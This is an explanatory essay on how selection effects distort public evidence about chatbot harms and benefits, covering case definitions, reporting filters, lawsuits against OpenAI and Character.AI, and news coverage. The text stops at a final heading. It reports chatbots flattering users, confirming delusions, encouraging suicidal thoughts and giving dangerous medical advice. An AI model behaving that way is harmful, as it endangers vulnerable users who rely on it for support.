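# Selection effects in public evidence about chatbot harms and benefits

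## From what happens to users to what the public hears

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude will discuss almost anything, while companion apps such as Character.AI and Replika offer a persona that users can befriend. Many people talk to chatbots about their personal problems. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) cites a nationwide survey in which a quarter of almost 11,000 teenagers aged 13 to 17 reported using chatbots for mental health support.

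The public learns about the results mostly from single cases. Bereaved parents sue a company, a newspaper describes a man who lost his job and his marriage to a delusion, or a user posts that ChatGPT spotted an illness the doctors had missed. Such cases can show that something happened, but they cannot settle what most people want to know, which is how many of those who use chatbots for advice or support come to harm, how many benefit, and compared with what. The obstacle is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the cases people see are not a random sample of all cases.

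### What a count of cases leaves out

Epidemiologists, who study how illness is distributed across populations, approach questions of this kind in three steps. According to *Lesson 1* of a course by the CDC, the US public health agency, they first decide what counts as a case, then divide the number of cases by the size of the population, and then compare the result with the rate they would normally expect.

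The number of cases a study reports depends on its case definition, the written criteria for what counts as a case. "AI psychosis", for example, is an informal label, not a diagnosis, for psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen during chatbot use. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of mental health patients at a Tennessee hospital system for words related to AI and kept the 73 patients who had a psychotic disorder. The raters judged that chatbot use had made the psychosis worse in 28 of them, and these became the AI psychosis group. Another 28 had woven AI into a delusion, but their notes documented no chatbot use. The remaining 17 had mentioned something neutral, such as asking ChatGPT for recipes. A looser definition that included every delusion about AI would have doubled the count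 to 56. Even with written criteria, the raters agreed on only 86% of their classifications and needed a colleague to break ties.

Exposure is the amount of use in which an outcome could have occurred, counted in users, conversations or time. For chatbots it is huge and poorly known. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced in July 2026 that it had more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By September it was reporting 1.2 billion a week, but someone who has two accounts, or who visits without logging in from two devices, can be counted twice, according to a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI researchers cited in Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. The total is also not the right measure of exposure for every question, because most of those users are not asking for help with a crisis,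 and someone who talks to a companion for six hours a day counts the same as someone who wants a packing list.

A rate is the number of outcomes divided by the amount of exposure over a stated period. Bergson and colleagues could calculate one because they knew how many patients they had searched. They found 28 cases among 215,712 patients, or about 1 in 7,700, over a little more than three years. This is a rate of documented cases among people already in mental health care, so it is of little use for estimating the rate among chatbot users in general. Most public collections of cases can't be used to calculate a rate. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, gathered 71 news articles about 36 cases and warned that they had no denominator, meaning no total of users or conversations to divide by. Suicide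 deaths made up 57% of the reports whose severity they could fully code. That percentage describes news coverage, so it would be a serious mistake to read it as the chance that a harmed user dies.

A chatbot's effect has to be measured against the background rate, which is how often an outcome would occur in the same people without the chatbot. People became psychotic, attempted suicide and recovered from bad months long before ChatGPT existed. With a billion users, some will do each of these things in the week after a long conversation even if the chatbot had no effect, just as some people fall ill in the week after a vaccination for unrelated reasons. The average person's risk is the wrong baseline, because someone who confides in a chatbot at three in the morning may already be in worse shape than average. The background rate also depends on whether that user would otherwise have phoned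 a friend, searched the web or talked to nobody.

The last quantity is the inclusion probability, the chance that a given kind of outcome ends up in a given public record. It depends on both the outcome and the record. A teenager's suicide after months of messages with a chatbot is probably more likely to reach a newspaper than a court. An adult's improved sleep after a few weeks of late-night advice has almost no chance of reaching either.

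### Six filters

Several things must all happen before an outcome reaches the public. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe the way into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure and reporting, capture, and scope. They were describing harms, but benefits have to pass the same filters, and with small changes the scheme also fits newspapers and courts.

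Aquilina reports a case that shows how easily an outcome can be lost early on its way to the public. A 13-year-old girl came to a British emergency department after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. She had delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents had taken away her phone and found thousands of messages she had exchanged with a chatbot over the previous three months. The chatbot had told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and its replies to questions about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers.

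Detection means that a harm occurs and somebody can notice it. The girl's illness was impossible to miss because she lived with her parents and became very ill quickly. An adult who lives alone and slowly stops seeing friends may have nobody around to notice the change. Many benefits are even harder to detect. If a chatbot helps prevent a suicide, for example, there is no event to notice.

Attribution requires someone to connect the outcome with the chatbot. In this case, that depended on the girl's parents looking at a confiscated phone. If they hadn't, her doctors would have had other explanations to pursue, because she also had a low-grade fever and had not slept. People can also blame or credit a chatbot that made no difference, and the filter then lets through a case it should have excluded.

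Next, someone must record what happened, and the record must survive. Users delete conversations, and a dead person's phone may stay locked. Bergson and colleagues could find only patients whose clinicians had mentioned AI in the notes, which is one reason they recommend routinely asking about AI use in psychiatric appointments.

At the disclosure stage, the record must reach someone who will report it. Most clinicians who see something similar to what Aquilina described in a case report will not write one, and confidentiality limits what they may say. Families may prefer privacy, and a company that holds the conversation has little incentive to publish it.

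Capture is the step at which a database, newspaper or court picks up the report. The databases that Mengesha and colleagues used draw mainly on news articles, so they probably won't include an account that circulates only among relatives, or on a forum in a language that few contributors read.

To enter a public collection, a report must also fall within its scope. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of volunteer submissions, defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. A case in which a chatbot persuaded a user to see a doctor in time does not fit this definition. Benefits of that kind therefore have zero probability of inclusion in such a database, however many people notice them and write them down.

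### Why the filters multiply

An outcome must pass each filter to reach the next, so its overall probability of inclusion is the product of the pass rates, each measured among the outcomes that reached that filter. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) gives an illustration in which 90% of infected people have symptoms, 60% of those seek care, and doctors report 55% of those who do. Each rate is above 50%, but the official count includes only about 30% of infections (0.90 × 0.60 × 0.55).

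Real losses of cases can be larger. Belgium's surveillance systems reported 280 cases of Legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia, in 2017. In *The burden of legionnaires' disease in Belgium, 2013 to 2017*, Fastl, Devleesschauwer and colleagues (2020) worked back through the steps at which cases go missing and estimated that there were 2,674. By that estimate, only about one case in ten was counted, even though there was a laboratory test for the disease and a legal duty to report it.

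Multiplication also turns modest differences between kinds of outcome into large ones. Suppose a dramatic harm has an 80% chance of passing each of the six filters and a quiet harm has a 50% chance. These figures are invented, since Mengesha and colleagues put no numbers on their filters. The dramatic harm would become public 26% of the time (0.8 to the sixth power) and the quiet one 1.6% of the time. The dramatic harm is less than twice as likely to pass each filter, but about seventeen times as likely to become public.

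The pass rates have to be conditional, as defined above, because multiplying averages from different groups can give the wrong result. Suppose there are two filters, and half of all cases pass each one 90% of the time while the other half pass each one 10% of the time. The average pass rate at each filter is 50%, and multiplying the two averages gives 25%, but 41% of cases pass both filters, nearly all from the half with the higher pass rates. Something similar is likely for chatbot harms, because the same features help a case pass one filter after another. A death, for example, brings in police and a coroner, gives relatives a reason to search the phone, and makes a better story for an editor.

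Mengesha and colleagues list features that affect whether a harm enters the public evidence. Inclusion is more likely when the harm is acute, dramatic, novel and clearly connected with AI, when it comes from a consumer product, and when the victim is an identifiable individual who speaks English, has resources and is willing to be heard. It is also more likely when the sector is regulated or the subject is fashionable. They give an intermediate position to harms that people detect and record but that meet resistance when someone tries to attribute or disclose them, such as cases of algorithmic bias that surface through litigation. Inclusion is least likely when the harm is slow, subtle or spread thinly over many people, when the victims are marginalised or far away, and when no institution keeps records or someone has an incentive to stay silent.

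For advice and support, the list puts an American teenager's suicide near the top, particularly if the parents have the chat logs. A middle-aged user in a small language community who takes mediocre marriage advice and ends up lonelier is near the bottom. The list is a considered judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits what Chung and colleagues found in the press, where deaths dominate and most of the coverage came from American outlets.

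### Exposure, rate and inclusion in one formula

The pieces fit together as follows:

expected public cases = exposure × rate × inclusion probability

"Expected" here means the statistical average over many repetitions; the actual number in any year will vary around it. In an invented example, a chatbot has 10 million users who turn to it for advice or support. In one year, 1 in 100,000 of them suffers serious harm, and 1 in 5 of those harms becomes public, so the public hears of 20 cases.

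If 40 cases become public the next year, the number of users may have doubled to 20 million, or the chatbot may have become more dangerous, harming 1 user in 50,000. Or nothing may have changed for users, and journalists and lawyers now find 2 in 5 harms. The factors can also change in opposite directions. Public cases would still double to 40 if the risk to each user halved to 1 in 200,000, as long as the number of users tripled to 30 million and just over a quarter of harms (4 in 15) became public.

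Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that nobody can reliably use uncorrected counts to tell a rise in risk from a rise in use or a burst of media attention. Of the 28 chatbot interactions in the Tennessee records that Bergson and colleagues classed as AI psychosis, for example, clinicians documented 24 after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that became known for flattering its users and agreeing with them. The model may have raised the rate, but ChatGPT's weekly users also grew from 140 million in January 2024 to roughly 850 million in December 2025, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected. Over the same period, clinicians had more and more reason to ask about chatbots. Bergson and colleagues say their design cannot establish causation.

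The share of cases that get reported can rise without anyone intending it. Reported cases of Legionnaires' disease in Belgium rose from 191 in 2015 to 280 in 2017. Fastl and colleagues mention climate change and an ageing population as possible reasons, but also growing awareness among doctors and a change in national health insurance, which began paying for a urine test in hospitals in September 2016. Gibbons and colleagues expect a larger share of cases to be counted in outbreak years, when intensive media coverage can prompt more people to seek care. News about AI psychosis could plausibly have the same effect, since a parent who has read one such story knows to check their child's phone for chatbot conversations.

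Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate exposure from rate for one chatbot harm. They estimated how many conversations involved US users seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of these the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. From user numbers and OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, they estimated 4 million support-seeking conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They used OpenAI's published scores for its successive models to estimate the share that went badly, which gave 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of bad conversations therefore rose about 1.7-fold while exposure rose about threefold, and the share that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%.

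The absolute size of these figures deserves little trust. OpenAI scored its models on conversations it described as challenging, and ordinary ones probably go wrong less often. The estimate also applies one company's numbers to the whole market. The direction of change is somewhat more reliable, because an error that stays the same in both years cancels out of the comparison. But when Mengesha and colleagues carried their own uncertainty through the calculation, the conclusion that exposure grew while harm per conversation fell received a weight of only 59%. The example does show that a growing total of harm does not rule out a falling rate, because exposure may have grown.

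### Harms and benefits with different chances of being heard

The example of the invented chatbot can also include benefits. Of its 10 million users, 100 suffer serious harm in a year, as before, and 100,000 get substantial help. The example assumes that the chatbot caused all of these harms and benefits. One in 5 harms becomes public, because serious harm brings in hospitals, lawyers and reporters, but only one in 10,000 benefits does, because most people who feel better tell no one or only a friend.

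| Invented case | Number of users | Chance of becoming public | Expected public cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | 100 | 1 in 5 | 20 |
| Substantial benefit | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| Serious harm, chances reversed | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Substantial benefit, chances reversed | 100,000 | 1 in 5 | 20,000 |

The 30 public stories about this chatbot describe two harms for every benefit, although its users experience a thousand benefits for every harm. Even if every story is accurate, the ratio of harms to benefits in them is too high by a factor of 2,000. That factor is the inclusion probability for harms (1/5) divided by the inclusion probability for benefits (1/10,000), so it would be the same even if the true numbers of harms and benefits were quite different.

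The lower half of the table swaps the two chances. The public now hears of 20,000 people the chatbot helped and, in 99 years out of 100, of nobody it harmed, although 100 users a year still come to serious harm. No real record is likely to be this extreme, but a page of customer stories on a company's website is skewed the same way, and so is a fan forum whose disappointed members have left.

The thousand-to-one ratio of benefits to harms in the upper half of the table is an assumption, so the table is not evidence for it. Twenty public harms would also be expected if 10,000 users had suffered some slower damage that had a 1 in 500 chance of becoming public. Counting cases also can't determine how many people with better sleep it takes to balance one death.

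### Survivorship, reporting and ascertainment bias

Selection effects go by several names. Three are worth distinguishing because they arise at different points and need different corrections.

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members who remain able and willing to be counted. If a company asks this month's users whether its chatbot helps them, it misses people who quit because they disliked it, people in hospital, and people who have died. This usually makes the chatbot look better than it is, but the bias can also run the other way. If people stop using a support chatbot once they have recovered, the remaining users will look worse off than the full group who started.

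Reporting bias occurs when people know about outcomes but are more likely to report some than others. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 accounts from people who reported harm to their own mental health or to that of a relative, partner or friend. Raters found descriptions consistent with delusional beliefs in 102 of them, or 55%. Someone whose brother came to believe he was a prophet has a stronger motive to report it than someone who wasted a year on a chatbot's bland encouragement, so the true share of delusions among harmed users could well be lower. These data can't establish whether it is, and the paper describes its findings only as "preliminary signal detection". The sample also excluded people with good experiences.

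Ascertainment bias arises earlier, when people look harder for some cases than others or recognise them more readily. A psychiatrist who has read about AI psychosis may ask a student about ChatGPT but not think to ask a retired farmer. The AI psychosis patients whom Bergson and colleagues found had a median age of 27.5. Young people may be more vulnerable, use chatbots more, or be asked about them more often, and the notes do not distinguish between these explanations. Bergson and colleagues list ascertainment bias among the study's limitations. Terms vary between fields, and Gibbons and colleagues use "under-ascertainment" more narrowly, for infections in people who never seek care.

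### Selection and causation

Even a register of every psychotic episode among chatbot users, with full transcripts, would not show how many of the episodes the chatbots had caused. It would only remove the distortion from selection, because every episode would have an inclusion probability of 1.

Even an unusually well-documented case can leave a chatbot's effect unclear. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who arrived at an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. Shah and Morrin had excerpts from his conversations, in which the chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradict medical advice, but the diagnosis was substance-induced mania. The chatbot may have harmed him by worsening the episode or making him harder to treat, but the excerpts cannot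 show how ill he would have become without it.

According to *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with AI, no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. The chatbot may have triggered the illness, amplified it, or merely become part of the content of a delusion that was already developing. This doesn't show that chatbots are safe, because a single case can rarely establish cause when the outcome also occurs without the suspected cause. Only delusions in excess of the background rate can be attributed to chatbots, and that rate is unknown.

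Testimonials of benefit also leave the cause uncertain, though this problem gets less attention. Low moods often lift within weeks whatever people do about them, and people tend to seek help when they feel worst. Someone who starts talking to a chatbot on the worst night of the year and feels better a month later is reporting a real improvement, but they might have improved without the chatbot. Even a million such reports, collected without selection bias, would not show whether the chatbot helped.

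## Which harms become lawsuits

Lawsuits give the most detailed public accounts of chatbot harm. A complaint can quote months of conversation, identify the model and describe a person's last weeks day by day. But few injuries lead to a lawsuit, and few of those suits reach a judgment about what happened, so the cases that courts decide have been selected twice.

### The litigation in late 2026

The first suits concerned companion apps. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, along with its founders and Google, over the death of her 14-year-old son. Moen (2026) follows the case to its end in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a review of court dockets published by an app maker. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims, so the case could proceed to discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence. She did not rule on whether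 the allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. That October Garcia's suit and those of three other families were dismissed with prejudice, meaning the plaintiffs cannot bring the same claims again. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy the same month, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

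OpenAI is now the main defendant. Matthew and Maria Raine brought the first wrongful-death suit against it in August 2025, after the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, according to their law firm, Edelson (2026). On 7 November 2025, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025) listed 13 product-liability suits against AI companies, eight against OpenAI and five against Character.AI and Google. By October 2026 there were "dozens" of private suits against OpenAI alone, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), in the newsletter Platformer.

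*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 new complaints on 13 and 14 October 2026. Eight came from states: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had sued in June, and the Canadian province of British Columbia in September. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling consumers that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. OpenAI replied that it has protections for young users that many other AI products lack.

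According to Moen, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury as of 25 October 2026. Moen's review covers federal dockets and the websites of attorneys general, so it could have missed a verdict in a private state-court suit, although the first such verdict against OpenAI would have been major news.

The largest known group of private suits is in California, where a judge combined 12 ChatGPT cases in February 2026. The petition attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) summarises eight of them. Five concern people aged 16 to 48 who died after suicidal thoughts, and three concern survivors who say that ChatGPT caused a delusional disorder. The plaintiffs in all eight blame GPT-4o. Deaths make up 63% of these cases, but that share is as poor a guide to what usually happens to harmed users as the share of suicides in press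 reports. Later suits cover a wider range. A man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. The founder of a support group for people harmed by AI is suing over several months of psychological harm, according to Tech Observer.

The number of suits is a bad measure of trends because it depends so much on when lawyers are ready to file. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven suits on 6 November 2025, which more than doubled the tracker's total. They were also investigating "dozens of other potential claimants". The eight state suits are also not independent of one another. Bernard and Hendrix found that they share lawyers and long identical passages, and seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans.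 Because of this overlap, the eight complaints are closer to one piece of evidence than to eight, though the states may well be right about ChatGPT.

### From an injury to a filing

Before a harm can become a lawsuit, someone has to suspect the chatbot. If a chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that the landlord may keep the deposit, the tenant loses the money and may never learn that the advice was wrong. Questionable legal advice has led to at least one suit against OpenAI, brought by the user's opponent in an earlier lawsuit. Barnes & Thornburg's *Lawsuit Alleges AI Chatbot Engages in Unauthorized Practice of Law* explains that the user had settled the earlier lawsuit and then asked ChatGPT how to get out of the agreement. The opponent sued OpenAI for interfering with the settlement and practising law without a licence. If the advice had hurt only the user, it might never have come to light.

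A lawsuit also requires that the conversations survive and that someone find them. Adam Raine's parents told NBC News in 2025 that they had searched his phone expecting to find an explanation in Snapchat messages or his search history. If he had deleted his ChatGPT conversations, they might never have connected the chatbot with his death. When a user dies without close relatives, there may be nobody to search the phone and nobody with the right to sue.

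Next, a lawyer has to decide that the case is worth the cost. American injury lawyers usually take a share of the award, often around a third, and earn nothing if they lose. In the California petition, the plaintiffs' lawyers estimated that preparing the eight cases for trial would require sworn interviews with at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. If someone lost $5,000 on bad tax advice, a third of that would not cover even a small part of such work. The defendant also has to be able to pay. OpenAI can, but there may be no such defendant when the harm came from a tiny companion app or a free model running on the user's own computer.

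Class actions let many people with small losses sue together, but only if their claims have enough in common. Claims over data collection can meet this requirement because the collection affects many users in the same way. For example, one of the private suits filed in October 2026 is a proposed class action over children's data. Claims over bad advice are much harder to combine because each user asked something different and did something different with the answer.

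The claim then needs a legal theory. In Garcia's case, Conway accepted that Character.AI was a product for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Plaintiffs therefore have good reason to complain about design. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) describes how they recast "bad outputs" as allegations about the system's architecture. As a result, the public reads complaints that focus on memory features, flattery and missing age checks, even if what hurt the user most was one terrible answer.

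Arbitration clauses can keep a claim out of open court. OpenAI's terms for American consumers have included one, with a short period in which new users can opt out. But in California such an agreement usually doesn't bind relatives who bring their own wrongful-death claim, and minors can often cancel their contracts. The clause is therefore most likely to stop adults who survive, which pushes the court record further towards deaths and children. Deadlines have a similar effect. California generally gives adults two years to sue over a personal injury, and that deadline is easier to miss when the harm is gradual than when it is a death with a clear date. Someone who slowly withdraws from their friends over three years may not realise that anything has happened until it is too late to sue.

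Most users live outside the United States, and few of them will sue in an American court. A Canadian mother did sue in California over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*, but she had to find lawyers in another country. A family that speaks no English would find this even harder.

David Rosenthal's case shows how a non-fatal injury can become a lawsuit. Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, told him what doses to take and reassured him when he went against his doctor. He says he was hospitalised with mental health problems soon after he began consulting it, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis, lawsuit alleges*. The hospital stay gives his injury a date and a medical record, and he is well enough to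 sue. If the same advice had left him tired and irritable for six months, he would probably have had no case. In another suit, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Many people must have received poor medical advice from chatbots but have little to sue over, because they ignored it or followed it without serious harm.

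State attorneys general can avoid some of these filters because they can bring a consumer-protection suit without an injured client who has large losses. This is why the October complaints cover poor tax advice and damage to critical thinking, which few private lawyers would sue over, as well as suicide and violence. But attorneys general also choose their targets, and most of them are elected politicians.

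### Why benefits have no counterpart

Nobody can sue a company for helping them. A user who left an abusive partner after talking to ChatGPT has no damages to claim, and so no reason to show the conversation to a court. Benefits therefore have no chance of appearing among plaintiffs' claims, as in the AI Incident Database.

A company can still cite benefits in its defence. Under one California test for defective design, a jury weighs a design's benefits against its risks, so OpenAI could present evidence that the same warmth that drew one user into a delusion has comforted many others. That evidence would come from a party with a strong interest in the result, and most of it would become public only if a case got close to trial.

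### From filing to judgment

Most American civil suits end without a trial, and those that reach trial are an unrepresentative sample. The legal scholars George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained why in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). In their model, a court finds the defendant liable if the defendant's fault exceeds some threshold. Each side estimates the degree of fault, with some error, and uses that estimate to judge its chance of winning. They settle if there is an amount that both prefer to a trial.

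Suppose a plaintiff would receive $3 million by winning, and a trial would cost each side $400,000 more than a settlement. If the plaintiff sees a 70% chance of winning, a trial is worth $2.1 million minus $400,000 to her, so she will accept anything above $1.7 million. If the company puts her chance at 50%, it expects a trial to cost $1.5 million plus $400,000, so it will pay up to $1.9 million, and the two can settle. If the company puts her chance at only 30%, it will pay no more than $1.3 million, and they go to trial. In general, trial follows when

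plaintiff's estimate − defendant's estimate > combined extra cost of trial ÷ amount at stake

With these figures the two estimates must differ by more than 27 percentage points ($800,000 ÷ $3 million).

When the company is obviously at fault, or obviously not, the two sides are unlikely to disagree much about who would win, so those cases are settled or dropped. The cases that go to trial are mostly close ones. As the parties' estimates of their chances become more accurate, the plaintiffs' share of victories at trial approaches 50%, whatever share of all disputes they would have won. A 50% success rate at trial could therefore occur whether most claims are strong or most are weak.

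The 50% result depends on assumptions that chatbot suits probably violate. One is that both sides have the same amount at stake, but OpenAI would lose more than the damages if it lost a trial, because the verdict would encourage other plaintiffs. It therefore has a reason to settle the cases it would probably lose and fight the ones it expects to win. Early verdicts could then favour the company even if most claims were sound. But parents who want a public finding may turn down generous offers in strong cases. The model also assumes that neither side has systematically better information, but the company starts with the internal documents. Steven Shavell showed in *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible* (1996) that when one side knows more than the other, plaintiffs' success rate at trial can take any value. The first few chatbot verdicts, whichever way they go, will therefore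 not be a reliable estimate of how many claims are justified.

Settlements prevent verdicts and can also keep the details of a case from the public. The terms of Garcia's settlement are not on the docket. According to Moen, a court notice from a New York plaintiff describes a "global settlement" with "numerous claimants", and in November 2025 the plaintiffs' lawyers said they represented several more families who had not yet filed against Character.AI. Some claimants may therefore have settled without appearing in a public record. Secrecy can protect families, particularly when the injured person is a child, but it also keeps outsiders from learning how many people received money, or for what.

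### What medical malpractice shows

The best measurements of the gap between injuries and lawsuits come from medicine. In the Harvard Medical Practice Study, doctors reviewed the records of about 30,000 patients hospitalised in New York State in 1984. They looked for injuries caused by treatment and judged which were due to negligence. Localio, Lawthers and colleagues (1991), in *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence*, then checked which patients had filed malpractice claims.

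Of the 280 patients with negligent injuries, eight had filed claims. After weighting the sample to represent the whole state, the researchers estimated that 1.5% of patients with such injuries had filed, with a confidence interval from 0 to 3.2%. The sample contained 47 claims in total, and in 39 of them the reviewers had found no negligent injury.

The researchers estimated that the state had 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims, a ratio of 7.6 to 1. The share of negligent injuries that led to a claim was much smaller than the one in eight those totals suggest, because most of the claims came from patients who had not been negligently injured. Similarly, dividing the number of chatbot lawsuits by an estimate of the number of harmed users would show how often harm leads to a suit only if every suit involved a real harm from a chatbot.

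A payment is also weak evidence of fault. Brennan, Sox and Burstin (1996) followed 46 claims from the same study until they closed. Patients received money in 10 of the 24 cases in which reviewers had found no injury from treatment, in 6 of the 13 with an injury but no negligence, and in 5 of the 9 with negligence. Permanent disability, not negligence, predicted payment. The sample was small, and the reviewers often disagreed about negligence. Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006) found a stronger link between payment and error in a much larger sample of 1,452 closed claims. Patients received compensation in 73% of the cases with an injury caused by error, but in only 28% of those without an error. The sample consisted entirely of claims, though, so it excludes injured patients who never filed one.

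The 1.5% figure should not be applied to chatbots. Hospital patients know who treated them, and every stay leaves a chart that an independent doctor can review. Chatbot users have a word-for-word record, which may make a claim easier to prove, but no outside reviewer has examined a random sample of these records for negligent injuries, and no settled standard defines a negligent answer. Chatbot harm also often depends on the user's own decisions, which makes causation harder to establish than when a surgeon cuts the wrong artery. But because of publicity, a teenager's suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT is probably far more likely to attract a lawyer in 2026 than an ordinary hospital injury was in 1984. As with hospitals, the court record can omit most injuries and also include some unfounded claims.

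### What discovery can bring out

Despite these gaps, litigation can produce evidence that is very hard to get otherwise, because a court can order a company to hand over documents it would never publish. Edelson's lawsuits over a shooting, for example, allege that OpenAI did nothing when the shooter opened a second account and continued the same conversations. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police. Internal messages could show who at the company knew about the conversations and why they decided as they did, which a news report usually can't.

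Legal proceedings can also reveal how widely a chatbot is used. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that a group of states in Character Technologies' bankruptcy cited company records of more than 21.6 million US accounts, a number they took from Kentucky's complaint against the company. In a copyright case in late 2025, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give The New York Times and other plaintiffs a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Such a sample could help researchers estimate how often chatbots give dangerous advice, although it would not show what happened to the users afterwards. But the plaintiffs wanted it as evidence of copying, and such orders normally restrict who may see the material and for what purpose.

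The documents that become public are also a selected sample, because each side's lawyers quote the ones that help their case. An internal email in which an engineer warns about suicidal users is strong evidence that someone at the company knew of the risk, but it is little help in estimating how large the risk was. If a case settles early, the documents may never become public, although a settlement can require their release. Minnesota's 1998 settlement with the tobacco industry required the companies to open millions of pages of internal documents to the public, and researchers have used them ever since.

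## Which cases become news stories

Lawsuits are easy to report because they give a reporter a named plaintiff, a date, quotations from the chat and a company that has to respond. Chung and colleagues reviewed 71 news articles about psychiatric harms. They recorded whether there was legal action for 45 of them, and 42 of those mentioned a lawsuit, so at least 59% of the 71 articles did. Much of the news therefore repeats the court record, in which many cases involve deaths or children. But editors also apply their own criteria, and they run some stories about cases that no lawyer has taken, including cases in which a chatbot helped.

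### What editors look for

Severity greatly affects whether a case becomes news. Readers can see why a death is important, but a reporter would struggle to interest them in someone who slept badly for a month. Novelty also matters. According to Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so tomorrow's headline would be the same as today's. Rarer deaths are easier to report as stories about individual people. The first suicides after long conversations with a chatbot were news in many countries, but the fiftieth will probably need some unusual detail to get coverage.

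The victim's identity also affects coverage. Indian journalists interviewed for *It's a battle for eyeballs and suicide is clickbait* all said the profile of the person who died was critical. One crime reporter expected educated readers to identify with "well-placed" victims, and one editor gave suicides in slums a low priority. Few Western editors would say this openly, but the death of a student with a promising future and a family willing to share photographs is probably more likely to get a long article than the death of an unemployed man of 55 who lived alone.

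Documents make a story easier to write and defend. Chung and colleagues coded the type of evidence for 61 articles, and chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of them.

A case is also more likely to become news if it fits a theme the press already covers. Once "AI psychosis" had become a familiar label, reporters could pitch a new case as another example of it, whereas they had to explain earlier cases from scratch. A run of similar stories can therefore appear even when cases have not become more frequent.

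Slow harms do badly on nearly all of these criteria. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, notes that growing dependency and subtle persuasion rarely produce a distinct event that anyone could report.

### News coverage and mortality statistics

The true mix of chatbot outcomes is unknown, so nobody can measure how far news coverage departs from it. The comparison is possible for causes of death, because official statistics cover nearly every death in the United States.

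Our World in Data compared US deaths from 15 causes in 2023 with the coverage those causes received in The New York Times, The Washington Post and the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of the deaths but 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half of the coverage. In The New York Times, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people that year, it was over 18,000 times.

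An earlier study by Calvin Isch of the University of Pennsylvania used 823,406 articles from 1999 to 2020. Gardiner and Allan's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death* reports that Isch found one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease and 36 articles for every death from terrorism, which is about 11,600 times as much coverage per death for terrorism.

These factors should not be applied to chatbots, because the researchers counted articles that mention a cause of death, and many articles about terrorism are not about a particular American victim. Two other findings are more useful here. The three outlets gave the causes of death similar shares of attention despite their different politics, so reading several newspapers would not have corrected the imbalance. Changes in death rates also explained only a tiny fraction of the changes in coverage, which is a reason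 not to treat a surge in chatbot stories as evidence of a surge in harm.

The dark tone of American AI coverage probably reflects the negativity of American news in general more than hostility to AI. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used language models to classify 12,924 English-language articles from North America, China, India and the Middle East. They estimated that a North American article about AI had a 33% chance of being negative, compared with 41% for an article about something else. In the other regions, where news was less negative overall, the figure for AI articles was 13 to 15%. But the sample ends in September 2024, before most of the stories about chatbots and suicide.

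### What keeps cases out of the news

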